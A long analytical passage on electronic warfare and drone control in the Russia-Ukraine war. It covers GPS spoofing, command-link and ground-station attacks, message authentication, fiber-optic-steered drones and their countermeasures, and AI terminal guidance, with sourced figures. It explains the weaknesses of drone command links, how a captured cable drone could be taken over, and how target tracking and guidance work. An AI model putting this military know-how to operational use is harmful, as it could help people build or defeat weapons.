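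The Finnish finding does not settle what happened in Lithuania or Latvia, where drones passed closer to the spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad. Yet even there, false signals could push a drone into Latvia without anyone in Russia having picked the oil depot. There is strong public evidence that Russia interfered, but only weak evidence that it chose the crash sites. Either way, the incursions hurt Ukraine politically. Ukraine apologized to Finland as early as March, DW reported, and the incursions have continued. At least four drones entered Baltic airspace on one night in November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

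Ukraine has also claimed to have diverted drones deliberately. In late November 2024 it turned 95 Russian drones away from their targets and sent several into Belarus, where fighter jets took off to find them, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Ukrajna visszafordítja az orosz drónokat* (2024), which relays a report in Le Monde. Ukrainian sources insisted that the drones had not strayed by accident.

#### False positions in Peru

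Ukraine's best-known spoofing system, Lima, makes phones in Kyiv show their location as Peru. Its operators, a unit called Night Watch, claim that in November 2025 it gave a false position to a hypersonic Kinzhal missile, which turned so sharply that it broke up. Lima's maker, Cascade Systems, claims to have diverted more than 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026. TechRadar's *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru* reports that The New York Times visited the operators but could not confirm the figures. The Wall Street Journal found that Ukraine will not disclose how often weapons come down because of interference rather than a malfunction, and that the two can be hard to tell apart.

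Giving a missile a false position on another continent can ruin its guidance, but the defender has little control over where it lands. Night Watch's commander claims that one Russian Oreshnik missile hit garages instead of a military target. Another diverted weapon could hit an apartment block, and Ukrainian officers concede that Lima sometimes disrupts their own drones too. Because the defender doesn't gain exclusive control of the missile, this is closer to denial than to takeover, even though it works by deception.

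Russia has responded with the same multi-element antennas that protect its receivers from jamming. Night Watch found them in wreckage at the end of 2024 and says the number of elements has since grown from 4 to 32, with each increase following an update to Lima. Ukraine is fitting its newer long-range drones with similar antennas, and with cameras and inertial sensors that hold a course without satellites.

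### Sending false commands

An opponent who can send commands that a drone accepts does not need to trick its sensors. In 2013 Samy Kamkar, an American security researcher, demonstrated a small drone that could take control of a popular model of consumer drone in flight, because that model did not properly check who was commanding it. Those drones were toys, but an armed drone with the same weakness would follow an intruder's commands just as it follows its pilot's.

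Confirmed battlefield cases are hard to find, and some headlines overstate what happened. In July 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru announced that a soldier had broken into a Ukrainian drone's system in real time, but the war correspondent it quoted described the soldier as an "invisible virtual passenger" who saw what the drone saw. The insurgents in Iraq had done the same with their $26 program. Armies also have good reason to hide a real success, since the other side would fix the flaw.

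### Infecting the ground station

Malware on the computers that control a drone could, in principle, let an opponent control it as the crew does. In September 2011 malware reached computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew Predators and Reapers over Afghanistan. Shachtman reported in *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* that the malware was recording pilots' keystrokes and had survived several attempts to remove it, though it had not stopped any missions and nobody had confirmed a leak of classified data.

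The U.S. Air Force (2011) disputed much of this. It said the program was a credential stealer, which collects login details, rather than a keylogger, and had not affected drone operations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the infected machines belonged to the ground control system but were separate from the flight controls. Shachtman (2011) wrote in *Get Hacked, Don’t Tell* that the base had kept quiet about the malware for two weeks and that the Air Force's own network defenders learned of it from the press. But the Air Force maintained that those defenders had detected it first and alerted the base.

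No evidence has emerged that anyone used the infection to steer a drone. But the incident showed that malware could reach computers isolated from outside networks. The malware was on portable hard drives that the Air Force had approved for moving data between systems. If it had reached the flight controls, encryption on the radio link would not have helped, because the station would have encrypted the intruder's commands along with the pilot's.

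### How authentication works

Encryption scrambles a message so that outsiders cannot read it, which would have protected the Predator's video. Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. A command link needs authentication more than secrecy, because an opponent who can send orders does more harm than one who can only read them.

In the most common method, the ground station and the drone share a secret key, which is a long random number. For each command, the station calculates a short code called a tag:

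tag = F(key, command)

The function F that computes the tag can be public. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the command if the result differs from the tag it received. Without the key, an opponent can do little better than guess. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an opponent who tried 1,000 tags a second throughout a 20-minute flight would have a 0.03% chance of getting a command accepted.

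The opponent could instead record a genuine command and send it again, since its tag would still be valid. To prevent such replays, the station numbers its commands and includes the number in the calculation:

tag = F(key, number, command)

The drone accepts a command only if its number is higher than that of the last command it accepted. If jamming destroys commands 4,072 to 4,090, the drone can still accept 4,091, but it will reject a recording of 4,050.

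Numbering leaves one gap, because an opponent might block an order, keep a copy and deliver it later, before any newer order arrives. An order to attack a supply truck could then take effect when an ambulance is standing in the truck's place. A careful designer therefore gives each order an expiry time. The drone then needs a clock that does not depend on satellite signals, because the opponent may be forging those too.

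None of these measures stops jamming. The drone can check a message's authentication tag only after its receiver has recovered the message, and jamming prevents that. Authentication can limit an attempted takeover to a lost link, but it cannot restore the link.

Satellite navigation needs a different method because its signals are broadcast to everyone. If every civilian receiver held the same secret key, anyone could extract it and forge signals. Instead, the satellites can sign their data with a private key that only the system's operators hold, and receivers can check the signature with a public key that can't be used to forge one. Humphreys urged the Department of Homeland Security to fund such signatures for civilian GPS, and Europe's Galileo satellites began offering them in 2025.

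Someone can mislead a GPS receiver without breaking the signals' encryption by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, because the receiver works out its position from their arrival times. According to Fox News, Humphreys also told the subcommittee that military drones were not at risk because their GPS signals are encrypted. That was too confident, and his written testimony was more cautious, warning that no spoofing defense is foolproof.

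Keys need protection from the day they are generated until the last machine that uses them is gone. If a thousand drones share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a single wreck can command the other 999. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss to one drone, and using a new key for each flight limits it further. Command links can also use public-key cryptography, so that a captured drone holds only a key that can check orders but not issue them.

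### Why cheap drones often go without it

The Predator cost about $4.5 million, yet it transmitted video that anyone could watch. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that a fix would have caused delays and raised the price, and some feared that encryption would make it harder to share urgent pictures with allies, according to a passage quoted in *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Willison, 2009). Bellovin suspected that cost, the handling of keys and the difficulty of encrypting video when engineers designed the aircraft had all played a part.

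Even a simple chip on a small attack drone can compute a tag in under a millisecond. Much of the equipment, however, descends from hobby radios, whose makers paired transmitters with receivers to prevent accidental mix-ups, not to keep out enemies. A 12-byte tag and number would also more than double the length of a 10-byte command, and longer messages need more time or bandwidth, which makes them easier to jam. Many pilots also prefer analog video because it gets grainy as noise increases, while an encrypted digital picture tends to freeze.

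Managing keys is probably the greater burden. Every one of Ukraine's mass-produced drones would need a key that matches its ground station, and crews swap drones, replace broken stations and hand over to one another under fire. A drone with the wrong key is as useless to its crew as a jammed one, so a measure meant to keep others from controlling a drone can also stop its own crew from controlling it.

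An enemy has little reason to take over a drone that flies for ten minutes and then explodes, when jamming its radio link will stop it. Leaving out authentication is a reasonable risk for such a drone. It is a poor risk for reusable ground robots and bomber drones, and worst for relays and mesh networks, because one false command could reach many machines through them.

### What remains after encryption

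Authentication verifies a key, so anyone who holds the key can pose as the controller. An enemy may get it from a captured drone, and jamming helps by bringing drones down intact. Radio Svoboda's *Що бачить російський дрон* (2026) describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop whose specialists study the design, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost constantly. Iran also claimed that it used what it had learned from previously obtained drones to capture the RQ-170. Designers can store keys in tamper-resistant chips or have the drone erase them after a crash, but a drone that erases its keys after every hard landing will sometimes lock out its own crew.

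The theft of a key is hard to notice, because a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a copy stays useful, but a machine cut off by jamming cannot receive the new key or learn that its controller has canceled the old one.

An insider can take over a link without stealing anything, because a valid key works the same for a bribed or mutinous officer as for a loyal one. SpaceX, similarly, could restrict Ukraine's satellite links without breaking any code. Nuclear forces guard against insiders by requiring two people to act together, and a drone force could likewise require two keys for the most dangerous orders. That would slow those orders and block them altogether if one key holder died or lost contact. Engineers could also program a drone to reject suspicious orders even when the key is valid, but it might then reject its rightful controller's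 corrections too.

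## Steering by fiber-optic cable

A drone steered by cable does not need a secret key, because it exchanges no radio signals with the pilot. The cable is a single strand of glass about as thick as a human hair. One end stays plugged into the pilot's ground station, and the rest is wound on a spool under the drone's body or at its rear. As the drone flies, the fiber unwinds and settles on the grass and trees behind it.

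The drone has to carry the spool. If the spool stayed beside the pilot, the drone would have to drag the whole length of fiber forward, and several kilometers of glass pulled through a forest would soon break. With the spool on board, the fiber unwinds as fast as the drone advances, so the part already laid hardly moves. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), a US Army lessons-learned paper, reports that fast drones can unspool cable without tangling even in forests, which surprised people who had expected constant breaks.

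A laser at each end turns electrical signals into pulses of light, usually on one wavelength for outgoing commands and another for returning video. The light stays in the strand because the core and the glass around it have different optical properties, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back inside. Some light escapes at sharp bends, and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that manufacturers often advertise fiber with extra bend resistance for drones. Ordinary telecom fiber loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer, so a tenth of the light is left after 50 km and a hundredth after 100 km. Equipment made for long telecom lines can still read a signal that weak.

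Jamming feeds noise into a receiver's antenna, but a drone steered by fiber-optic cable gets its commands through the cable. The 10-watt jammer on the supply truck in the earlier example would not break the drone's link at any distance. An opponent would have to get hold of the fiber to send false commands. Crews who find drones by their radio transmissions have almost nothing to detect, though Braszko notes that the onboard electronics emit very weak radio noise and that a little more leaks out near the pilot.

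Hills and the radio horizon don't block a signal sent through fiber-optic cable. A pilot can fly the drone into a bunker or land it behind a wall without losing the video, which stays sharp until impact. Cable drones also don't interfere with one another's signals, so many can work in a small area if they keep clear of each other's fibers.

### Spool weight against warhead and battery

In June 2025 Serhiy Beskrestnov, the adviser who later described the jamming operation around Kyiv, reported that a Chinese firm had made a 50 km spool of fiber for Russia that weighed 3.8 kg, or 76 grams per kilometer, according to UNIAN's *Оптоволокно на 50 кілометрів*. The table uses that rate to calculate the weight of other lengths and gives the fiber's cost at two prices, about $4 per kilometer before the recent shortage and $30 near its peak.

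| Cable length | Spool weight | Fiber at $4/km | Fiber at $30/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.8 kg | $40 | $300 |
| 20 km | 1.5 kg | $80 | $600 |
| 30 km | 2.3 kg | $120 | $900 |
| 50 km | 3.8 kg | $200 | $1,500 |
| 100 km | 7.6 kg | $400 | $3,000 |

A common attack drone carries up to 1.5 kg of explosives, so a 20 km spool weighs as much as its warhead. The builder has to shrink the warhead, fit a smaller battery or buy a bigger drone. Beskrestnov expected the 50 km spool to go on a large agricultural drone that could lift both it and a warhead. The spool gets lighter as fiber unwinds during the flight, but the motors have to lift its full weight at takeoff.

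The large canister also makes the drone easy to spot, according to a drone maker or specialist quoted in The Moscow Times' *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (2026). Braszko adds that a long trailing fiber catches the air like a sail, so pilots need special training. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov* (2025) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, confirmed in November 2025 that Russia was attacking supply routes with cable drones that reached 50 km. He described them as heavy, slow and sensitive to wind, and said Russia rarely used them because they were hard to control.

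### Snags and breaks

Braszko's finding about forests seems to conflict with the experience of Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Raid Regiment. He told Business Insider that the cable is not very strong and can tear when it catches on an obstacle, according to a summary by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. Both can be right, because a drone that flies straight and fast leaves its fiber lying still, while one that circles a building wraps the fiber around it and then pulls. A drone that doubles back can also cut the fiber with its own propellers. Neither source reports how many flights end this way.

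Braszko writes that no drone can yet wind its fiber back in, so every turn around an object adds to the risk. UNITED24 Media's *China Boosts Drone Component Exports to Russia Tenfold* reports that a Chinese-Russian group has combined the glass fiber with Kevlar thread to make it more durable. The thread adds weight, so the cable would probably have to be shorter.

Zhluktenko doesn't consider cable drones very effective for direct attacks, because they are slower than radio-controlled ones. He prefers them for close reconnaissance and ambushes. A pilot can land one beside a road, stop the motors and watch through the camera until a vehicle comes. A radio drone could seldom do this, because its signal would be blocked on the ground. Some Ukrainian pilots fake a breakdown and attack the soldier who comes to look. A British doctor working in Ukraine described Russian drones that sit in the grass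 until a group of soldiers walks past.

### From Kursk to most of the front

Russia first used fiber-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. Those troops depended on a single supply road, from Sumy to Sudzha, which the drones could watch continuously. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did and withdrew in March 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Its evidence that the drones contributed comes largely from strike videos published by Russian war bloggers, which leave out the misses. Still, a single road within cable range was a nearly ideal target for the drones.

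Ukraine copied fiber-optic steering and by early 2026 had approved more than 80 drone designs of its own. The Birds of Magyar unit was flying one with a range of about 40 km. Pilots often had to carry three to five ground stations to their positions because the stations were incompatible. Verzun (2026) reported in *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line* that troops would start testing a standard station in April 2026.

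Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that cable drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only one part of Ukraine's forces and measures use, not hits. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* found that most of Russia's small first-person-view drones are now steered by fiber-optic cable.

In November 2026, a Chinese company, Jiangxi Guangbo, was offering Russian buyers reels of fiber-optic cable 70, 80 and 100 km long, according to Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026). At 300 yuan per kilometer, the longest costs about $4,515. The offer is weak evidence that drones fly 100 km on a cable. According to The Insider's *Chinese firm markets AI-guided interceptor drones and long-range fiber-optic systems*, the company showed its fiber system at a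 naval exhibition in June and also pitched it for underwater drones and torpedoes. These can carry a 7.6 kg spool much more easily than a small aircraft can.

The other development is already in use at the front. On November 19 Beskrestnov said that Russia had stepped up its use of fiber-controlled Molniyas, the cheap fixed-wing drones. They fly at only 50 meters, have a range of up to 30 km and can send back high-quality reconnaissance pictures, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Russia had tried this a year earlier, but it did not catch on then. Wings need less power than rotors to carry weight, so the spool probably shortens a Molniya's range less than it would a quadcopter's.

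The weapon has also spread beyond Ukraine. Hezbollah has killed Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon with fiber-optic drones, most of which carry 10 to 29 km of cable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber-Connected Military Drones Are Rewriting Modern Warfare* (2026). Sudanese militias and Mexican cartels have them too.

### Who sells the glass

Drone makers now compete for fiber with the builders of AI data centers. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that high-quality fiber had risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometer, bringing the cost of fiber for a 30 km drone to almost $1,000. In May, 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* gave lower prices for Chinese fiber, $2.33 per kilometer in 2025 and $5.83 in 2026. The figures probably differ because of quality, date and the number of middlemen. For a force that launches 100,000 drones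 a month with 20 km of cable each, a rise from $4 to $30 per kilometer would increase the monthly fiber bill from $8 million to $60 million.

Analysts at Huatai Securities, a Chinese investment bank, expect drone makers to need 146 million km of fiber-optic cable in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by UA.NEWS. That looks high, because Ukraine and Russia together plan to build about 6.5 million first-person-view drones. Every one would need 22 km of cable to reach that total, and many still fly by radio. But estimates of Russia's production plans vary widely, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief has put Russia's target alone at 7.3 million drones.

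Neither Russia nor Ukraine can currently make the fiber. Russia's only plant, in Saransk, has been out of action since Ukrainian strikes in spring 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Forced to Rely on Chinese Optical Fiber Imports* (2026). Ukraine has developed its own spool, the Silkworm, which fits both ground robots and drones, but it still has to import the fiber. Russia buys centrally and in bulk. Chinese customs recorded 528,000 km of cable going to Russia in August 2025 and 116 km to Ukraine, according to Washington Post findings cited in *China sharply increased drone component exports to Russia since late spring*. The actual gap in supply is smaller because Ukrainian firms buy through intermediaries.

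A Chinese fiber manufacturer can refuse to sell Ukraine more cable, but it can't stop a drone already in flight, as SpaceX could by cutting off its satellite link. Even so, some Ukrainian manufacturers are turning to satellite terminals because they have become cheaper than a coil of fiber. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone company Vyriy, joked that a satellite link would let a pilot fly from a café in Kyiv, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*.

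### Scissors, nets and guns

A single jammer can protect everything around it from many radio-controlled drones at once, but defenders have to physically stop each cable-guided drone or target its pilot.

Some soldiers carry scissors and cut every fiber they see, Zhluktenko said. A drone at 60 km/h covers a kilometer a minute, so a soldier who finds its fiber while the drone is still 5 km from its target has five minutes to cut it. Finding the right fiber is difficult because those left over from earlier flights look the same as one in use. In December 2025 Censor.net published footage from a National Guard special forces unit working its way through forests covered with thousands of kilometers of fiber, nearly all of it from earlier flights.

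Fiber glints in sunlight, and several strands that start from the same spot reveal a launch site. Braszko recommends watching for such spots and attacking the pilots there. Pilots may be 10 to 20 km from the drone, so defenders usually need drones or artillery to reach them. Crews can make the trail less useful by launching from a new place each time.

Nets stop drones whatever control link they use. In February 2026 Ukraine planned to cover up to 4,000 km of roads near the front with nets by the end of the year, according to *Kyjev odpovedá na ruský teror unikátnou kupolou* in the Slovak daily Pravda. By August engineers had protected just over 1,184 km of supply routes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *У Нацгвардії показали нестандартні рішення у відповідь на загрозу FPV-дронів*. If both figures refer to the same program, it had reached about 30% of its goal almost eight months into the year.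 Crews also weld net cages onto their vehicles.

Radio detectors can't find fiber-optic drones, so defenders trying to shoot them down rely on radar, cameras and microphones. The extra weight of the spool makes the drones louder. Ukraine has equipped more than ten units with a gun turret that finds and tracks a drone, calculates its path and fires after a person presses one button, according to Forsal's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*. Israel has bought computerized rifle sights for the same purpose. These weapons also work against radio drones and drones that steer themselves, so they would remain useful if Russia abandoned fiber.

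### How the cable does on the four tests

The link that lets a controller recall a weapon also gives an intruder a way in, as the first section explained. A fiber-optic cable largely avoids this problem because it keeps the pilot in contact without a radio receiver that an intruder could transmit to.

A drone steered by fiber-optic cable reaches its target despite jamming, unless the fiber breaks or someone shoots the drone down. Its greatest strength is that the pilot can hold back or call off an attack. If an ambulance pulls up beside a targeted supply truck, the pilot can see it clearly and turn away until about the last second, when human reactions are too slow. The clear picture also helps the pilot tell a real truck from an inflatable one. A drone waiting in ambush is like a landmine, except that the pilot is watching and can let a civilian car pass. This benefit depends on the pilot,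 since the cable transmits an order to attack the car just as reliably.

Steering by fiber-optic cable gives the operator nearly exclusive control of the drone. An enemy who recovers a wreck gets no key that works on other drones. Someone could in principle take over a drone lying in ambush by cutting its fiber and plugging in a compatible ground station, which standard equipment would make easier, but destroying the drone is simpler. The cable does not protect against a disloyal pilot or an enemy who captures the ground station.

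A broken fiber leaves the drone as isolated as jamming would, and what it does next depends on its programming.

### Long range, return flights and large numbers

The cable cannot replace radio on long flights. At 76 grams per kilometer, a 500 km fiber would weigh 38 kg. The signal would also lose 100 dB, leaving one ten-billionth of the light, so the cable would need amplifiers along the way. Russia's heavier attack drones fly too far for cable, and most use mesh radio networks instead.

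A drone that returns keeps releasing cable on the way back, so flying 10 km out and 10 km back uses 20 km of fiber. If it takes a different route back, it leaves a loop of cable across the countryside, and if it takes the same route, it risks flying into the cable it laid on the way out. A ground robot may have to drive over its own cable. Fiber therefore suits single-use weapons better than bombers and supply robots meant to make many trips, though crews use it for some of these when jamming leaves no alternative.

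The hardest limit on using many drones at once is the number of pilots, because a person has to fly each drone by its camera picture all the way to the target. At 60 km/h a 30 km flight takes half an hour, so even a pilot who never paused could attack only twice an hour. One person might watch several drones waiting on the ground, but could steer only one at a time. Software that helps with flying raises the number somewhat, but human pilots struggle with more than five drones at once, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. In the same article Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's committee on artificial intelligence, judged that fiber had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. He was speaking in 2025, when fiber was cheap. He was comparing how well a single drone attacks, which leaves out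 the number of pilots needed. An attack by 700 cable drones at once would take about 700 pilots.

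## Terminal guidance: letting the drone finish the attack

A fiber-optic cable keeps the pilot connected until impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the drone then flies the last stretch on its own.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, toward an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his screen, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. In combat, the software takes over for the last 500 meters. The test is good evidence that the mechanism works, but The Fourth Law chose the place, the car and the drone, so the result can't be used to estimate how often it works.

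### From the lock to the impact

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes step by step how another widely used system, the VGI-9, works. The targeting function stays off until the pilot enters a PIN code before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use it. The pilot then flies by the camera picture, with an enlarged inset for inspecting possible targets and a reading of how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the interference gets too strong, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area.

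Once the pilot has confirmed a target and locked on, the software flies the final approach. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections to the drone's aim, for example toward the thinner armor on a tank. If the link fails, the drone continues without those corrections.

The Fourth Law sells its version as a module with a camera and a small computer board, which cost $50 to $100 in early 2025. The pilot flips one switch, and a red square appears around the target. One program then follows the target in the picture while another flies the drone. A neural network, software trained on many example images, keeps redrawing the target's outline.

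### How the software finds the target again

A video camera typically delivers about 30 pictures a second, so the target must still be close to its old position in the next picture. The simplest tracking software stores the patch of the picture inside the square at the moment of the lock. In the next picture, it searches a small area around the old position, compares each candidate patch with the stored one and moves the square to the best match. It needs no information about what a truck is.

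The target's appearance keeps changing, however. Halving the distance doubles its width in the picture, and a truck that turns a corner shows its side instead of its rear. The software therefore has to keep updating the stored patch. If it updates too slowly, the patch no longer matches the truck. If it updates too quickly, the patch picks up bits of background, and the square may end up on a bush the truck has just passed, a problem engineers call drift.

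Something similar may have happened to a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, in footage published in January 2024. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War (Stepanenko, 2025), says the drone locked on to an armored vehicle, then turned aside at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The footage alone doesn't show why it turned.

A neural network that recognizes vehicles can reduce drift by pulling the square back onto the nearest one. But the nearest vehicle may not be the one the pilot marked. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his system has a memory bank of motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he marks a car from two or three kilometers away, the software adjusts the mark to fit the car. This helps a pilot who can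 see only a blurry dot, but it also leaves the software to determine which object the pilot meant. If a truck and an ambulance are parked side by side, the software's choice may depend on a few pixels.

Suppose a cheap camera has a 90-degree view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide. At 500 meters the picture spans a kilometer of ground, so each pixel covers about 1.6 meters and a 6-meter truck is only about 4 pixels long. A lens with a 30-degree view would make the truck about 14 pixels long, but the pilot would see much less of its surroundings.

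That arithmetic fits a Ukrainian developer's complaint, cited by Stepanenko, in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognize targets at 500 meters. CSIS, relying on interviews with the military and manufacturers, reports that systems recognize targets at 1 km on average in combat and at up to 2 km in the best conditions. Both can be true if the systems behind the CSIS figures had better cameras or narrower lenses.

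### Steering toward a moving target

The simplest steering rule is to keep the drone pointed at the target. This works well against a parked truck, but if the truck is moving, the drone keeps heading for its current position, so it curves in behind the truck and has to chase it.

Homing missiles commonly use a better rule called proportional navigation. The software measures how fast the direction to the target is changing and turns the drone's course the same way, usually three to five times as fast:

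turn rate of the drone = N × turn rate of the line to the target

The drone stops turning when the direction to the target stops changing. If the distance is also shrinking, the two are on a collision course. Sailors use the same principle when they treat an approaching ship on a constant bearing as a collision risk.

Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h is 500 meters from a truck that is crossing its path at 50 km/h. On a collision course, the drone would aim 30 degrees ahead of the truck and reach it in about 21 seconds. If it kept pointing at the truck instead, it would take 24 seconds and end up chasing the truck from behind. If the truck were moving at 80 km/h, the drone would have to aim 53 degrees ahead and fly for 30 seconds.

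A narrow lens lets a drone lock on early but makes crossing targets harder to follow. A camera with a 30-degree view sees only 15 degrees to either side, so a drone flying nose first toward a point 30 degrees ahead of a moving truck would lose sight of the truck. A quadcopter can fly partly sideways to keep its camera on the target, but a fixed-wing drone with a fixed camera mostly can't.

Onboard steering helps even without jamming, because it avoids the delay of the radio link. CSIS puts that delay at two to three seconds, in which a truck at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 meters. Manufacturers claim that the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h, and that a competing kit, ZIR, can hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h.

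Pilots who spoke to Euromaidan Press in 2025 were less impressed. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, said the software his unit had tested did poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle crossing uneven ground. The vehicle bounces, changes speed and may disappear behind a rise, which makes it harder to track and to predict its path. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said the software works poorly around trees and can mistake puddles with a metallic glint for vehicles. He found it most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible. In one attack on a hidden vehicle, his team switched the software on only after the first drone had hit.

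### The lock has to come before the link fails

The lock is a command, so the pilot has to send it before jamming cuts the link. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 meters around a valuable object, while large stations cover much wider areas. Against a portable jammer, a pilot can lock on from 500 meters and let the drone cross the jammed area alone.

The truck in the earlier jamming example cut the control link when the drone was still about 2 km away. A pilot who needed the drone to be within 500 meters to lock on would be unable to do so. Cruise control could carry the drone closer, but only in a straight line and without a target.

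This problem was common. According to Stepanenko, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in summer 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. The developer who complained about the cameras said that Ukrainian forces struggled even to get quadcopters with this software within range of a target. He found that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly farther.

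Satellite links avoid the jammers along the front but can fail at the moment of attack. The Hornet, a fixed-wing drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through Starlink. A steep dive or sharp turn can point its antenna away from the satellites, as Dmytro Zhluktenko, the analyst from the 413th Raid Regiment, explained in an interview summarized in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The attack maneuver can therefore break the link even without jamming.

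Russia has also reportedly placed Starlink jammers along some of its main supply routes. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), each could cover about 20 square kilometers, equivalent to a circle with a radius of 2.5 km. An operator who could lock on to a target only from 1 km away would lose contact before the drone got that close.

### How much does it raise the hit rate?

In the most widely quoted estimate, CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

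Bondar based these figures on interviews with people who use or sell the systems, not on a trial. The study calls the gain three- to fourfold, which is right for a starting point of 20%, but from 10% it would be seven- or eightfold. Frontline operators told her that small-drone missions typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. For those pilots, the success rate would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Terminal guidance may therefore matter most to an army that has to send new pilots into combat quickly. Operators can learn the basics of such systems in a day or less, according to the study.

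A hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before they get close enough to lock on, and hits with 45 of the remaining 60, its hit rate is 75% of the drones that locked on but 45% of those launched. The definition of a hit is loose too, since soldiers accept a "reasonable" radius. The drone will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where the armor is weak enough for the hit to destroy it.

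Stepanenko was much more skeptical in June 2025, three months after the CSIS study. She found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and that both had turned to fiber-optic cable after struggling with the software. One Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years still called it "raw" and said it performed only moderately well on frontline drones.

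The two reports agree on scale. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine contracted in 2024, or about 0.5%. They disagree on quality, probably in part because manufacturers and their closest customers describe systems that trained crews have set up properly, while many units received worse ones.

Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but that interest collapsed by June, after another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. He has a commercial reason to blame a rival, but the article also reports that soldiers who had paid for disappointing upgrades stopped buying them.

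Terminal guidance can be worth buying even if it raises the hit rate only modestly. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, Ukraine's defense technology accelerator, estimated that a simple system costs about $150 per drone. If the drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, the upgrade pays for itself once it raises the hit rate to about 20%. Units that gave up on their kits in 2024 presumably saw less improvement than that, or paid more.

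Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that higher capability "can make you 10,000 times more effective". That figure can't refer to hit rate, because a drone that already succeeds one time in ten can improve at most tenfold. The 2025 rates may now be too high or too low. Makarchuk said that year that the share of drones reaching their targets was falling steadily, but the software has had more than a year to improve since then.

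### Adoption since 2024

The 10,000 drones of 2024 were only those that Bondar could confirm. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, she said the true total might be much higher. She also estimated that Ukraine's military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million. By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. Use had apparently grown strongly, but the total was probably well short of a million.

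Stepanenko's assessment of scale was out of date by mid-2026. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that large-scale use of AI targeting began on small quadcopters in 2025 and on medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. From spring 2026, the fixed-wing drones attacked Russian supply convoys relentlessly.

Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a September Janes report (Rozouvan, 2026). That is about 110 a day, and it implies more than 5,000 AI-guided attacks with a single model in one quarter. The figures come from one unnamed defense source and count drones used, not targets hit. At Euromaidan Press's estimate of $5,000 to $12,000 each, the Hornets would have cost between $50 million and $120 million.

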